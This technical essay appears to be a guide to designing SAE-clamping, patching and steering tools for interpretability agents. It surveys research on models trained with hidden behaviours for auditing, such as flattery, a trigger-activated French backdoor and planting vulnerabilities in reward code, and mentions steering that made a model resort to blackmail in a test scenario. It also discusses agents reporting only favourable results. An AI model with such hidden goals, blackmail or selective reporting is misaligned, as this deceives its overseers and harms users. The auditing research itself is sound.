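### Clamping an SAE feature and keeping the error term

For an activation $h$, write $f_i$ for the strength that the SAE gives feature $i$, $\hat{h}$ for its reconstruction and $e = h - \hat{h}$ for the error term. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the standard procedure for clamping a feature: compute the error, replace $f_i$ with the target, rebuild the activation from the edited features, and add the error back. Because everything except feature $i$ stays the same, the procedure reduces to one line:

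$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (t - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. Feature clamping is thus a kind of steering in which the amount depends on how active the feature already is.

Suppose a toy SAE has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and assigns them strengths of 2.5 and 3.5 for the activation (3, 4). The reconstruction is (2.5, 3.5) and the error is (0.5, 0.5). Clamping the first feature to 10 gives (10.5, 4), whereas clamping the direction (1, 0) itself gave (10, 4), because the error adds 0.5 along that direction. Clamping the feature to zero likewise leaves (0.5, 4), so a little of the concept may survive the ablation. This can happen in real SAEs, because a common training method makes them systematically underestimate the strength of active features.

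If the software leaves out the error, clamping to 10 gives (10, 3.5). The second entry changes from 4 to 3.5, although the agent didn't ask for that change. A comparison with an ordinary baseline then mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes such a set-up, which passes the edited reconstruction to the next component and makes the error correction optional.

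How much this matters varies from one SAE to another. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a test on an image model that skips some attention heads to save computation. Replacing the activation with its unedited reconstruction lowered accuracy by only 0.12 percent and hardly changed which heads the model used. But the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations in the error term, and losing that much could change the output even without an edit.

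A designer can test for the problem by clamping a feature to its current strength. With the error term in place, the activation stays at (3, 4) and the output matches the baseline. Without it, the activation becomes (2.5, 3.5). If a tool has to use the bare reconstruction, its baseline should use it too, so that the two runs differ only in the edit.

The functions below keep the operations apart. The last one uses the one-line formula, which never replaces the original activation with the reconstruction.

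```python
def steer(h, v, amount):
    """Add a fixed amount along the unit vector v."""
    return h + amount * v

def clamp_direction(h, v, target):
    """Set the level along the unit vector v to target."""
    return h + (target - h @ v) * v

def clamp_feature(h, sae, i, target):
    """Set SAE feature i to target, keeping the error term."""
    return h + (target - sae.encode(h)[i]) * sae.decoder[i]
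```

### The 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) made feature clamping widely known in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They clamped one feature at a time at every token position and left the error term unchanged. They set clamp values as multiples of the highest activation they had seen for the feature.

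Scaling Monosemanticity clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum activation, and the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transport infrastructure to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Both features were inactive on the original prompts, so these experiments confirmed their labels on different texts from those used to write them.

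They clamped a feature for errors in computer code in both directions. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent bug. When they clamped it to a strongly negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the correct code's output. With the same negative clamp and a prompt for a new line of code added at the end, the model rewrote the code without the bug, though this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

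Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature to values outside its observed range to get interesting results. They suspect that related features normally activate together, so one feature has to be exaggerated to have the same effect alone. When they set a feature to around 100 times its observed maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

They also compared features with steering vectors made from one or two example texts, using seven cases they had picked because feature steering succeeded in them. The vectors worked about as well in two cases, and only the features worked in the other five, but this choice of cases favoured features.

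### Feature clamping compared with activation patching

To test whether a part of the model represents a country, an agent could clamp an SAE feature labelled "Italy" to a chosen value, or it could patch activations between the Italy and Germany prompts.

Clamping requires the SAE to have a feature for the concept and that feature to be labeled correctly, and neither is certain. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE. An agent studying one of the other boroughs would have had no feature for it to clamp. Patching needs no SAE or labels because it copies the activation unchanged.

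Patching depends on the second prompt instead, because it copies everything the component carries. In the worked example, patching changes 3 to −1 and 4 to 2. If the first number stands for the country and the second for the kind of fact the prompt asks about, a change in the output could come from either. "The capital city of Germany is" is a good match for "The capital city of Italy is" because only the country differs, while "The largest car maker in Germany is" would be a poor match because the kind of fact differs too.

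The methods also differ in how natural the new activation is. A patched activation is one that the model really produced, but the rest of the run still comes from the original prompt, so later layers may receive a combination that never normally occurs. A clamped activation contains a number that someone chose. It can be ten times higher than anything in the data, or negative, which an SAE feature never is by itself. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that steering Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by subtracting 1,000 units of one feature's direction made the activations about 1.5 times as long as normal and turned them by about 50 degrees.

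Distortion on this scale makes a changed output hard to interpret. In one version of their method, Khoriaty and colleagues clamped a feature labelled as refusal to −500 whenever any of ten other features, for hazardous and other sensitive topics, was active. Accuracy on the dangerous questions fell to 27.2 percent. But a strongly negative refusal feature should make a model refuse less. The most likely explanation is that the edit disrupted the model's processing of those questions, so an agent could learn little about refusal from the result.

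Clamping is also convenient for studying tone, topic or behaviour, because an agent can hold a feature at one level for as long as the model generates text. A patch applies to a particular position in a particular pair of prompts, so it is better suited to questions about the next token.

A positive result supports a different conclusion for each method. If clamping the "Italy" direction to a high value makes the model write about Rome, that direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it in another way. If a well-matched patch changes the answer, the model uses the information in the patched component on that prompt, but the result doesn't show how the component encodes it.

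Combining the two can avoid some of these problems. The agent can run the second prompt, read off its level along $v$ and use that number as the clamping target:

$$h + (h' \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the example, this gives (−1, 4). The value along $v$ is one that actually occurred, and the 4 is unchanged. The agent still has to assume that $v$ is the right direction, but it no longer has to guess a target value. It could start with ordinary patches to find a component that matters, then use this narrower operation to test which direction within that component is responsible.

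### Two features that both looked like "green"

A label based on the texts that activate a feature can mislead, as Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) show in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They asked a model to name the colour of grass in one word and looked at the features active on the prompt. These features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but has features that can write to several later layers.

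Features A and B were both active on the same token, sat in similar middle layers, responded to texts about green and made "green" tokens more likely. But inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A didn't change it.

The difference came from the features' connections. Feature A mainly influenced later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours, while Feature B influenced features for naming colours, including one that promoted the word "green". This suggested that Feature A would matter when the model had to give a hex code, so the researchers asked it for the hex value of green. Inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

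An agent with only the labels would have had no reason to prefer B. If it had clamped A to zero, it might have concluded that the model does not use a "green" feature to answer the question. The clamp's result would have been correct, and the mistake would have come from the label. Patching would have avoided this mistake, because a patch from a matched prompt about another colour changes both features at once, but it could not have shown which feature was responsible.

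To see whether connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the output on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of that feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. A list of the later features each candidate influences improved the score to 0.381, and all the available information improved it to 0.355.

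Ten groups are a small sample, but the result agrees with an earlier one on Claude 3 Sonnet. In two examples that Templeton and colleagues examined closely, the correlation between how active a feature was and how much ablating it changed the output was only 0.12. An agent with an intervention call can inhibit each of five similar features in turn instead of predicting which one matters. Predictions are more useful for choosing which five to test out of thousands.

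The choice of operation affects such a test. For the ten groups, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by a negative number. This has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it suits testing whether an active feature contributes to an answer. Adding a feature can also show what it would do if it became active. In another experiment, the researchers looked for a feature that could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it usually refuses. They added "desperation" features, and one of them produced blackmail while the other candidates had no effect.

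### How well SAE features steer

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) suggests that some SAE features steer well but are hard to pick from the texts that activate them. Tan, He and colleagues gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, cats and job postings, and asked them to find the best feature for each among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They compared the agents' choices with reference features that experts had selected.

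The best agent's features distinguished texts about the concept from other texts nearly as well as the experts' features did, scoring 92.91 out of 100 against 98.92. The gap was much larger for steering, where the best agent's features scored 31.47 out of 100 and the experts' scored 57.75. For the steering score, a language model rated how strongly the steered text expressed the concept, from 0 to 4, and the researchers subtracted the rating for unsteered text or for text steered with a random direction, whichever was higher. The two steering scores correspond to gains of about 1.3 and 2.3 rating points.

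The agents could not run steering experiments, so the gap does not show that they are bad at them. Their only tool measured which features were active on texts they wrote, and the researchers tested steering after the agents had submitted their answers. Some of the reference features also came from public steering presets, so people had probably chosen them because they steer well.

Activation strength can be a poor guide to how well a feature steers, so an agent that always picks the most active feature could miss a better one. In one case, the feature that GPT-5.6 Sol chose reached activations of only 3.5 to 10 on Portuguese test sentences, compared with 14.4 to 19.4 for the experts' feature. But it scored slightly higher on steering, 88.8 against 85.0, and the steered model introduced itself in fluent Portuguese.

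Jørgensen and Hansen got better results by changing how they chose and labelled features. They matched features to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", kept the best matches, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, these features came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features with their usual labels did much worse, in line with earlier AxBench results that had made SAEs look like poor steering tools.

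Asking the model to include the concept still worked better overall. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products for that reason. The comparison with prompting matters less for an interpretability agent, because getting a model to write about baseball with a prompt doesn't show whether one particular direction inside the model can cause this.

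Even a feature with a clear effect may have a different one when other features are changed too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the directions of three related features in Qwen3-1.7B, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting any one of them left recipes and car instructions intact, but subtracting all three replaced much of the text with placeholders. A strict detector flagged placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. An agent that tested the features only one at a time would have missed this effect.

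A feature's effect can also change with steering strength. The feature labelled as AI self-disclaimers was most active on phrases in which a model says it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, the model often switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone, even though adding the feature should have made them more common. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, though a similar switch in Gemma 2 2B was cleaner. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent switch, so it is unclear how common such switches are. An agent that made only one call, at 1,000, could have labelled the feature as one that suppresses disclaimers.

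## Choosing the layer, the token position and the strength

A call that computes $h + \alpha v$ needs a layer, at least one token position and a value for the strength $\alpha$. For each of these, the agent can choose a value in the call, the tool can search for one, or the developer can set it in advance. Patching needs no strength, because the replacement activation comes from a real run and already has a natural size.

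### Layer

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and compared the tools an agent could use to find them. Their steering tool always steers Llama 3.3 70B at layer 40 of 80. The agent supplies a message, and optionally a system prompt and a conversation ID, and gets back a steered and an unsteered reply. The call has no argument for layer, position or strength.

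This suits the task, because the agent only has to find out what a model does, not which layer is responsible. It also can't waste calls on layers where steering has no effect. But if the two replies look alike, the agent can't tell whether the vector is irrelevant or layer 40 is the wrong place to add it.

An agent that studies how a model computes an answer must be able to specify a layer. The patching tool of Haklay and colleagues takes a list of (layer, head) pairs, with `None` in place of the head for an MLP. For example, `(8, 3)` means head 3 in layer 8, and `(10, None)` means the MLP in layer 10. The researchers still choose which component the agent has to explain and name it in the instructions, but the agent can compare that component with others on the same prompts in a single call.

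An agent that can choose layers freely can also name layers that don't exist. An example in the tool's documentation includes `(12, None)`, which is valid in GPT-2 medium but not in GPT-2 small, where the last layer is 11. The tool should reject such a pair and return the valid range.

With SAE features, the SAE usually determines the layer. Parkhamchuk and Payne took all their features from an SAE trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, so their agent has no layer to choose.

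The best layer can depend on the vector, even for the same target model and outcome. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their working before they answer. These models often propose an answer and then reconsider it, starting the next sentence with a word such as "Wait". The researchers built one vector from the difference between high and low stated confidence, and another from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They tried both vectors at two places in every layer and measured the probability of a word like "Wait".

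The confidence vector had its largest effect in the middle layers. The other vector's effect rose in the middle layers and then stayed about the same up to the last layer. In Olmo 3 32B, an open reasoning model, the confidence vector worked best at layer 23 and the other at layer 43. The two worked about equally well when each was applied at its best layer. An agent that could steer only at layer 43 would probably have underrated the confidence vector.

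### Searching layers and strengths together

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) searched for a layer and a strength at the same time. They had trained Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a hidden marker. They wanted steering to make the model describe this behavior in English when asked about itself. They computed a vector for each layer from the difference between the model's activations on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts.

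A sweep of nine layers, from 12 to 28, at strengths of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 covered 36 combinations. The best combination, layer 22 at a strength of 1.5, produced a correct description in English in at least one of five attempts on 8 percent of the test prompts. At layer 28 and a strength of 3, the model wrote 99.8 percent of its outputs in French, so it performed the habit instead of describing it.

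Layer and strength interact. The model switched partly to French at layer 24 with a strength of 3, and also at layer 26 with a strength of 1.5. A search that fixed the strength at 3 and then compared layers would have missed the best combination. Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried steering at all layers at once, with a strength of only 0.25 because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. This gave a correct description on 5 percent of prompts.

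The best setting from a large search can easily disappoint, as a second stage of this search shows. Kutsyk and Zieliński tried 126 variants of a correction that pushes activations back towards coherent English. To save time, they tested each setting on only 36 outputs and supplied the opening words of the model's reply, such as "Yes. Sometimes I respond in". The best variant succeeded on three of the 36 outputs (8.3 percent), compared with two (5.6 percent) for layer 22 without the correction.

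On a larger test with no opening words, the order reversed, with the corrected variant succeeding on 2 percent of prompts and the plain one on 8 percent. Kutsyk and Zieliński attribute the variant's drop to the missing opening words, but its earlier lead was only one output among so many settings and could also have been luck. Cheng and colleagues guarded against such luck by choosing the layer on one set of reasoning traces and measuring the effect on another. A tool that searches on the agent's behalf should also use separate data for choosing and measuring.

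### Token position

Haklay and colleagues identify token positions by number, so their agent needs the target model's tokenization of each prompt. Counting words is unreliable, because punctuation marks are often separate tokens and an unusual name can span several. Many programs also insert a special token at the start, which raises every other token's number by one. The helper `get_token_indices_in_prompt` returns every token in a prompt with its number, and the documentation advises calling it before the other tools.

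An example in the same documentation gets this wrong. It is meant to patch "Italy" in the prompt "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is", and it gives the position as 10. Counting from zero, with the full stop as token 7, position 10 is the second "city" and "Italy" is at 12. The model's computations at "city" can't depend on "Italy", because "Italy" comes later. The other prompt mentions Austria first and Germany second, so an agent that reused position 10 would copy information about Austria and might interpret the result as evidence about Germany.

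The patching tool also takes a separate position for each prompt. Suppose an agent wants to patch the last position of "The capital city of Italy is" with the activation from the last position of "The capital city of the United Kingdom is". The word "is" has position 5 in the first prompt and position 7 in the second. If the tool used position 5 for both, it would fetch the activation at "United", before the model had processed "Kingdom". For the last position, the agent can avoid counting by using −1, as the toolkit's logit lens example does.

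Specifying the source and target positions separately also lets an agent copy activations from one position to another. In the France and Italy prompt, it could copy a head's output at the first "is" to the second "is" and see whether "Paris" becomes more probable.

Such an experiment depends on the agent knowing which position is which, and the documentation is confusing. The activation moves from the counterfactual run into the source run, but the documentation describes the source positions as the ones to "patch FROM" and the counterfactual positions as the ones to "patch TO". If the two positions differ, an agent could swap them and patch the wrong tokens without seeing an error. Names such as `read_position` and `write_position` would be clearer.

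Steering calls often have no position argument because the developer has decided to steer everywhere. Sheshadri and colleagues and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* both add the vector at every token position. The change then affects the prompt and every token the model writes, and later positions also attend to the altered vectors at earlier ones. This works well for bringing out a tone or hidden behaviour over a whole reply, but it can't show where in the prompt the model uses the information the vector represents.

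Cheng and colleagues used both approaches on the same question. First they steered at a single position, the end of an answer proposal, and measured the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait". In Olmo 3 32B, subtracting the confidence vector raised this probability by 36 percentage points and adding it lowered the probability by 22. This shows that the vector can affect the decision at that point, but the model might still have written the same solution afterwards.

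They then steered continuously from a proposal in the middle of the working. Across three models, adding the vector shortened the response by an average of about 1,300 tokens and removed about four later proposals. Subtracting it lengthened the response by about 2,500 tokens. Steering from the start of the response, before the positions of the proposals are known, also shortened it.

An agent that can choose the position could first steer at one position to test a specific claim, then steer continuously to see whether the effect lasts. It should not assume that the same strength suits both, because a change that is harmless at one position may disrupt the text when the tool repeats it at a thousand.

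### Why raw strengths are hard to compare

A strength of 5 means "add five times this vector", so its effect depends on how long the vector is relative to the activation. The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Activations in the residual stream usually get longer from layer to layer because every component adds to them, so the same addition is usually a larger relative change in an early layer than in a late one.

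The table below uses invented numbers for two vectors, A and B.

| Setting | Average activation length | Vector length | Length added at strength 5 | Share of average length | Strength for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A, early layer | 20 | 4 | 20 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Vector A, late layer | 100 | 4 | 20 | 20% | 12.5 |
| Vector B, late layer | 100 | 1 | 5 | 5% | 50 |

All three rows use a strength of 5. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, adding it turns the activation by 45 degrees in the first row, 11 in the second and 3 in the third. The angle matters because most models rescale an activation to a standard length before a head or MLP reads it. An agent that found an effect only in the first row might conclude that the early layer is special, when it had just turned the activation further there.

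A tool can avoid this by letting the agent specify the share of the average length. If the share is $r$, the average activation length at that layer is $\bar{n}$ and the vector's length is $\lVert v \rVert$, the raw strength is:

$$\alpha = \frac{r\,\bar{n}}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In code, the conversion takes two lines:

```python
def raw_strength(share, v, activations):
    """Convert a share of the average activation length to a strength.

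    activations: one row per token position, all from the layer to be steered
    """
    average_length = activations.norm(dim=-1).mean()
    return share * average_length / v.norm()
```

The designer should leave the first token of each prompt out of `activations`. In many models, its activation has a far larger norm than the others and would distort the average.

Published strengths are more useful, and look less extreme, after this conversion. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, for example, measured the distortion at a strength of 1,000. A vector at right angles to the activation would cause that much distortion if it were about 1.1 times as long as a typical activation.

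For an SAE feature, the designer can use the feature's normal activation as the unit of strength. Suppose one feature typically reaches 8 when it is active and another reaches 80. A raw strength of 40 is five times the normal level for the first and half the normal level for the second. With the normal activation as the unit, the agent can see immediately whether it is asking for a level that occurs in real text. Templeton and colleagues used this kind of unit for their clamps.

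Vectors made from the difference between two groups of activations also have a natural unit, because at a strength of 1 the tool adds the average gap between the groups. Cheng and colleagues steered with strengths of 1 and −1, so each change was as large as the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence activations.

Vectors of equal size can still have different effects. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied what Llama 3.1 8B does when a developer's instruction conflicts with the user's, for example when one asks for a bulleted list and the other for a numbered one. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13.2 percent of its intelligible replies. They computed one vector for each of four conflicts and added each at layer 12 with a strength of 5, which gave compliance rates between 11 and 26 percent. The average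 of the four vectors, at the same strength, raised compliance to 39.5 percent. Standard units let the agent compare vectors fairly and attribute a difference in effect to a difference in direction.

### What happens as strength increases

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that as the push towards a concept gets stronger, most related words become more probable up to a point and then less probable.

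They prove this for a simplified model that turns each prompt directly into a vector and then into logits. The steering vector is the average activation on prompts with the concept minus the average on prompts without it. For each token $z$, a score $M(z)$ measures how strongly the token goes with the concept. It equals the average log-probability of the token after the first group of prompts minus the average after the second. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of each token from $p(z)$ to:

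$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}}$$

Steering thus multiplies each probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. As $\alpha$ increases, a token gains probability as long as its score is above the current probability-weighted average. But that average rises as high-scoring tokens gain probability, and it eventually passes every score except the highest.

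Suppose the prompt is "The evening was", the vector stands for joy, and only three continuations are possible. Their scores are 0 for "long", 1 for "pleasant" and 2 for "joyful".

| Strength | "long" | "pleasant" | "joyful" | KL divergence from unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 4.22 |

The probability of "pleasant" rises to about 32 percent at a strength of 2.25 and then falls. An agent that tested only a strength of 5 would see the probability drop from 9 to 6 percent and could conclude that the joy vector suppresses the word. Something similar may have happened with Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's self-disclaimer feature, although the theory covers single tokens and a different kind of vector.

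Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive several other results:

- Tokens outside the target concept reach their peak at a lower strength than tokens within it. There can therefore be a useful range in which the concept is prominent but the model still has several words to choose from.
- The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve. It changes slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.
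- Steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, the loss grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength costs about four times as much.
- The strength at which a token peaks depends on the prompt, so no single value is best for all prompts.

Real transformers also rescale the final vector just before the unembedding matrix, so at a very high strength almost nothing but the steering direction is left, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. When the researchers steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness" and "laughter".

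The simplified model is unrealistic because it treats a concept as a fixed set of words and allows only one concept per prompt. But experiments on eleven language models, with concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics, mostly produced the predicted curves. The exceptions included cases where a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the text broke down.

### Three ways to set the strength

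The developer can test a range of strengths before the agent starts. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for two vectors, one from the difference between an honest and a deceptive reply, and the other from the difference between opening words that tend to draw out a confession and neutral ones such as "I'd be happy to help with that." They tried strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, with 20 questions and 12 models set aside for developing tools. At each strength, a language model that had been told the hidden behaviour judged how many replies gave strong evidence of it.

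Higher strengths revealed more but made the replies less coherent. The researchers chose 0.75 for the honesty vector and 1.25 for the other vector, and the agent used these values in every call. This makes runs easy to compare, and the agent doesn't have to search for a strength.

The test used to choose the strengths had two weaknesses. All 12 development models had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, so the chosen strengths may not suit models with the tougher kind. The test also counted evidence of the real behaviour but not false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues later found that honesty steering often made models admit to problems they didn't have, and the agent then followed these false leads. Including models with no hidden behaviour in the sweep could have shown how often this happened at each strength.

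The tool can instead find a strength for each vector while the agent works. The `steer_generation` tool of Parkhamchuk and Payne compares the steered and unsteered probabilities using KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the unsteered probability of token $i$ and $q_i$ the steered one, a common form is:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i q_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero when steering changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. It suits an automatic search because it can keep rising with strength while the probabilities of individual tokens go up and down, as in the joy example. If a designer wanted a divergence of about 1 in that example, the tool would try a strength of 1.5, which gives too little divergence, then 3, which gives too much, and then strengths in between. The best strengths in Parkhamchuk and Payne's experiments were around 2 to 3, and higher strengths produced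 gibberish. These numbers apply to their tool and features, so another designer should copy the search procedure rather than the range.

A KL search takes little compute because it doesn't need a second model to judge the text. But it measures only how much the output changed, so a vector that promotes the right concept can have the same KL divergence as one that promotes random punctuation.

The third method uses a language model to judge whether the steered text is coherent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a binary search for the highest strength at which each vector still produces coherent text, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano as the judge. Suppose the limit is between 0 and 16. The search tries 8, and if the text is coherent, it tries 12. If the text at 12 is incoherent, it tries 10, and if that is coherent, it tries 11. These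 four tests narrow the range to one unit, whereas a sweep in steps of one would need about 15.

Binary search assumes that coherence only gets worse as strength increases. One unlucky sample or bad judgement can send it into the wrong half of the range, so a tool should test several outputs at each step. The method also picks the most exaggerated text that still makes sense, which is ideal for finding out what a model's training was about. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained to love cats began with "a cozy cat coffee". But text at that strength is weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

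Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. The second step is to search below that limit for the strength that expresses the concept best without reducing prediction quality by more than a set amount.

The check for collapse is essential because broken text can score well. In one setting that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried, an automatic checker found that 27.6 percent of replies followed the developer's instruction, more than double the unsteered rate, but 98.3 percent of the replies were loops of repeated text. The researchers therefore labelled every reply for quality and calculated compliance only among the intelligible ones. A tool that does this should also return the number of intelligible replies, because the agent could otherwise put too much trust in a percentage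 based on only a handful.

### Whether the agent should control the strength

Exposing strength is useful mainly because the agent can then measure a dose-response curve, which shows how the effect changes as strength increases. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered with the average of their four vectors, compliance kept rising beyond a strength of 5, to 45.6 percent at 6 and 53.0 percent at 7, then levelled off. By 10 the text had become severely repetitive, so a result at that strength alone would have been hard to interpret. The steady rise before the text broke down makes it more likely that the vector influences the choice between instructions.

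A curve can also show that an average is misleading. The experiment covered four conflicts between instructions and tested each one twice, so that each instruction was the developer's once. At a strength of 7, compliance was above 65 percent in six of these eight cases and remained close to zero in the other two. An agent that can vary the strength can check whether such cases need a higher strength or don't respond to the vector at all.

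The operation also affects the curve. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also clamped the direction to targets that matched the additive strengths. The peak was almost the same, at 52.2 percent, but the text stayed coherent at more extreme settings. An agent that switches from adding to clamping should therefore look for the limit again.

The disadvantage is the number of calls this can take. Five layers, four positions and six strengths make 120 combinations, far more than the about 14 calls that Haklay and colleagues' agent made per component. If each combination needs its own call, an agent that makes a similar number of calls can test only a small part of the grid.

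An agent that can choose its settings freely may also report only the ones that seem to work. Suppose a vector has no real effect, but each setting has a 5 percent chance of producing a striking result by luck. An agent that tries 20 independent settings has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one such result. If its report describes only that setting, readers will think the vector has a real effect.

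Hiding the strength removes this temptation and saves calls, but it can also keep the agent from learning how the effect changes with strength. In AuditBench, the agent can't check whether a confession that appears at 0.75 also appears at 0.25, or whether it appears only at strengths just below the point where the text breaks down. If Taimeskhanov and colleagues are right that the best strength depends on the prompt, a fixed strength will also be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

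A designer can get most of the benefit of both approaches by having one call cover several strengths. The agent would choose the vector, the layer and the positions. The tool would find the highest usable strength, run the prompt at zero and at perhaps four evenly spaced strengths up to that limit, and return all the results. The agent would then see how the effect changes with strength, and it could not skip strengths that might give inconvenient results. It could still request a particular strength for a follow-up test, as a share of the average activation length, and the tool could run a random direction at the same strength for comparison.

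## Returning sampled text

After an intervention, the tool has to show the agent what changed. The most direct way is to sample a reply from the target model and return the text, as the steering tool in AuditBench does.

### The AuditBench call

Sheshadri and colleagues named the function `sample_with_steering_vector`. It replaces the agent's ordinary chat function and takes the same inputs: a message, an optional system prompt, and an optional ID of a conversation to continue.

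The tool adds the agent's system prompt to a standard one, which tells the target that it is PRISM-4, a fictional model. The researchers trained the hidden behaviours into this persona, so an agent that could delete the standard prompt might switch off the behaviour it was looking for.

The target generates its normal and steered replies in parallel. Each has its own conversation ID, and the agent can fetch either transcript later with `get_conversation_history`. Every call includes a normal reply, so the agent can still chat with the target as usual and can't forget to collect a baseline.

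### How the vectors are built

Both of the tool's vectors come from contrastive pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ mainly in the property of interest. The target model reads each text, and the software records the layer 40 activation at the last token. With $n$ pairs, the vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation for the text with the property and $h_i^{-}$ is the activation for the text without it. The subtraction removes much of what the two texts share, such as their topic and format.

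The honesty vector uses a single pair of texts. In both, the system prompt casts the model as a child development expert who must play down parents' legitimate worries. A user then asks whether the model is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The model admits this in the honest text, while in the dishonest one it denies it and calls itself helpful, harmless and honest.

One pair can't separate honesty from everything else that differs between the two replies. The honest reply also says yes and confesses to a harmful design, so the vector may push a model towards confessing even when it has nothing to confess. That would explain the false confessions that honesty steering produced. Adding pairs in which the honest answer is a denial would help to separate honesty from confession.

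The other vector is averaged over four or five pairs (the paper gives both numbers). Each pair has one probing question and two possible openings for the reply, one leading and one neutral. For example, one question on the researchers' list asks what the model would reveal in debug mode. The leading opening says that debug mode is active and breaks off at "Primary directive is to", while the neutral one just offers to help. Steering with the difference between the two should make the model reply to any question the agent asks as if it had begun with the leading opening. But many of the leading openings imitate leaked logs or private thoughts, so the vector may also carry some of that style.

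Sheshadri and colleagues recompute both vectors for every target, because the same texts produce different activation differences in models with different weights. They also tried vectors for four personas, including a pirate and a cartoonish villain. Although these used more pairs (50 each), their contrasts were less relevant and revealed less about the hidden behaviours of the development models, so the agent never received them.

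### Separate histories and a short steered reply

The two conversation histories have to be separate. If both replies went into one history, the steered text would be in the target's context when it generated its next normal reply, and that reply would no longer show how the target behaves without steering.

From the second turn on, the steered and unsteered branches differ in both steering and conversation history. Suppose the target's first steered reply hints at a secret goal and its second describes the goal. The vector could be responsible for the description, or the description could follow from the hint already in the conversation. To find out, the agent would need to continue the steered conversation with steering turned off, which a designer could allow with an argument such as `steer=False`.

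The tool stops the steered reply after 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. This saves compute and space in the agent's context, and steered text often gets less coherent as it goes on. However, the agent misses anything that would have come later in the reply. For example, one AuditBench model plants vulnerabilities in the reward functions it writes, and 100 tokens of code may end before the vulnerable line.

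The length cap applies only to the steered reply, so the agent may compare a complete answer with one that stops mid-sentence. It could mistake the missing ending for an effect of steering. The tool should either cut both replies at the same length or mark where it cut the steered one.

### What text can show

Many behaviours can't be identified from a single token. The AuditBench models include one that always flatters the user, one that gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and one that subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent could recognise any of these from a few paragraphs of sampled text, but would struggle to choose two candidate next tokens whose scores would reveal them.

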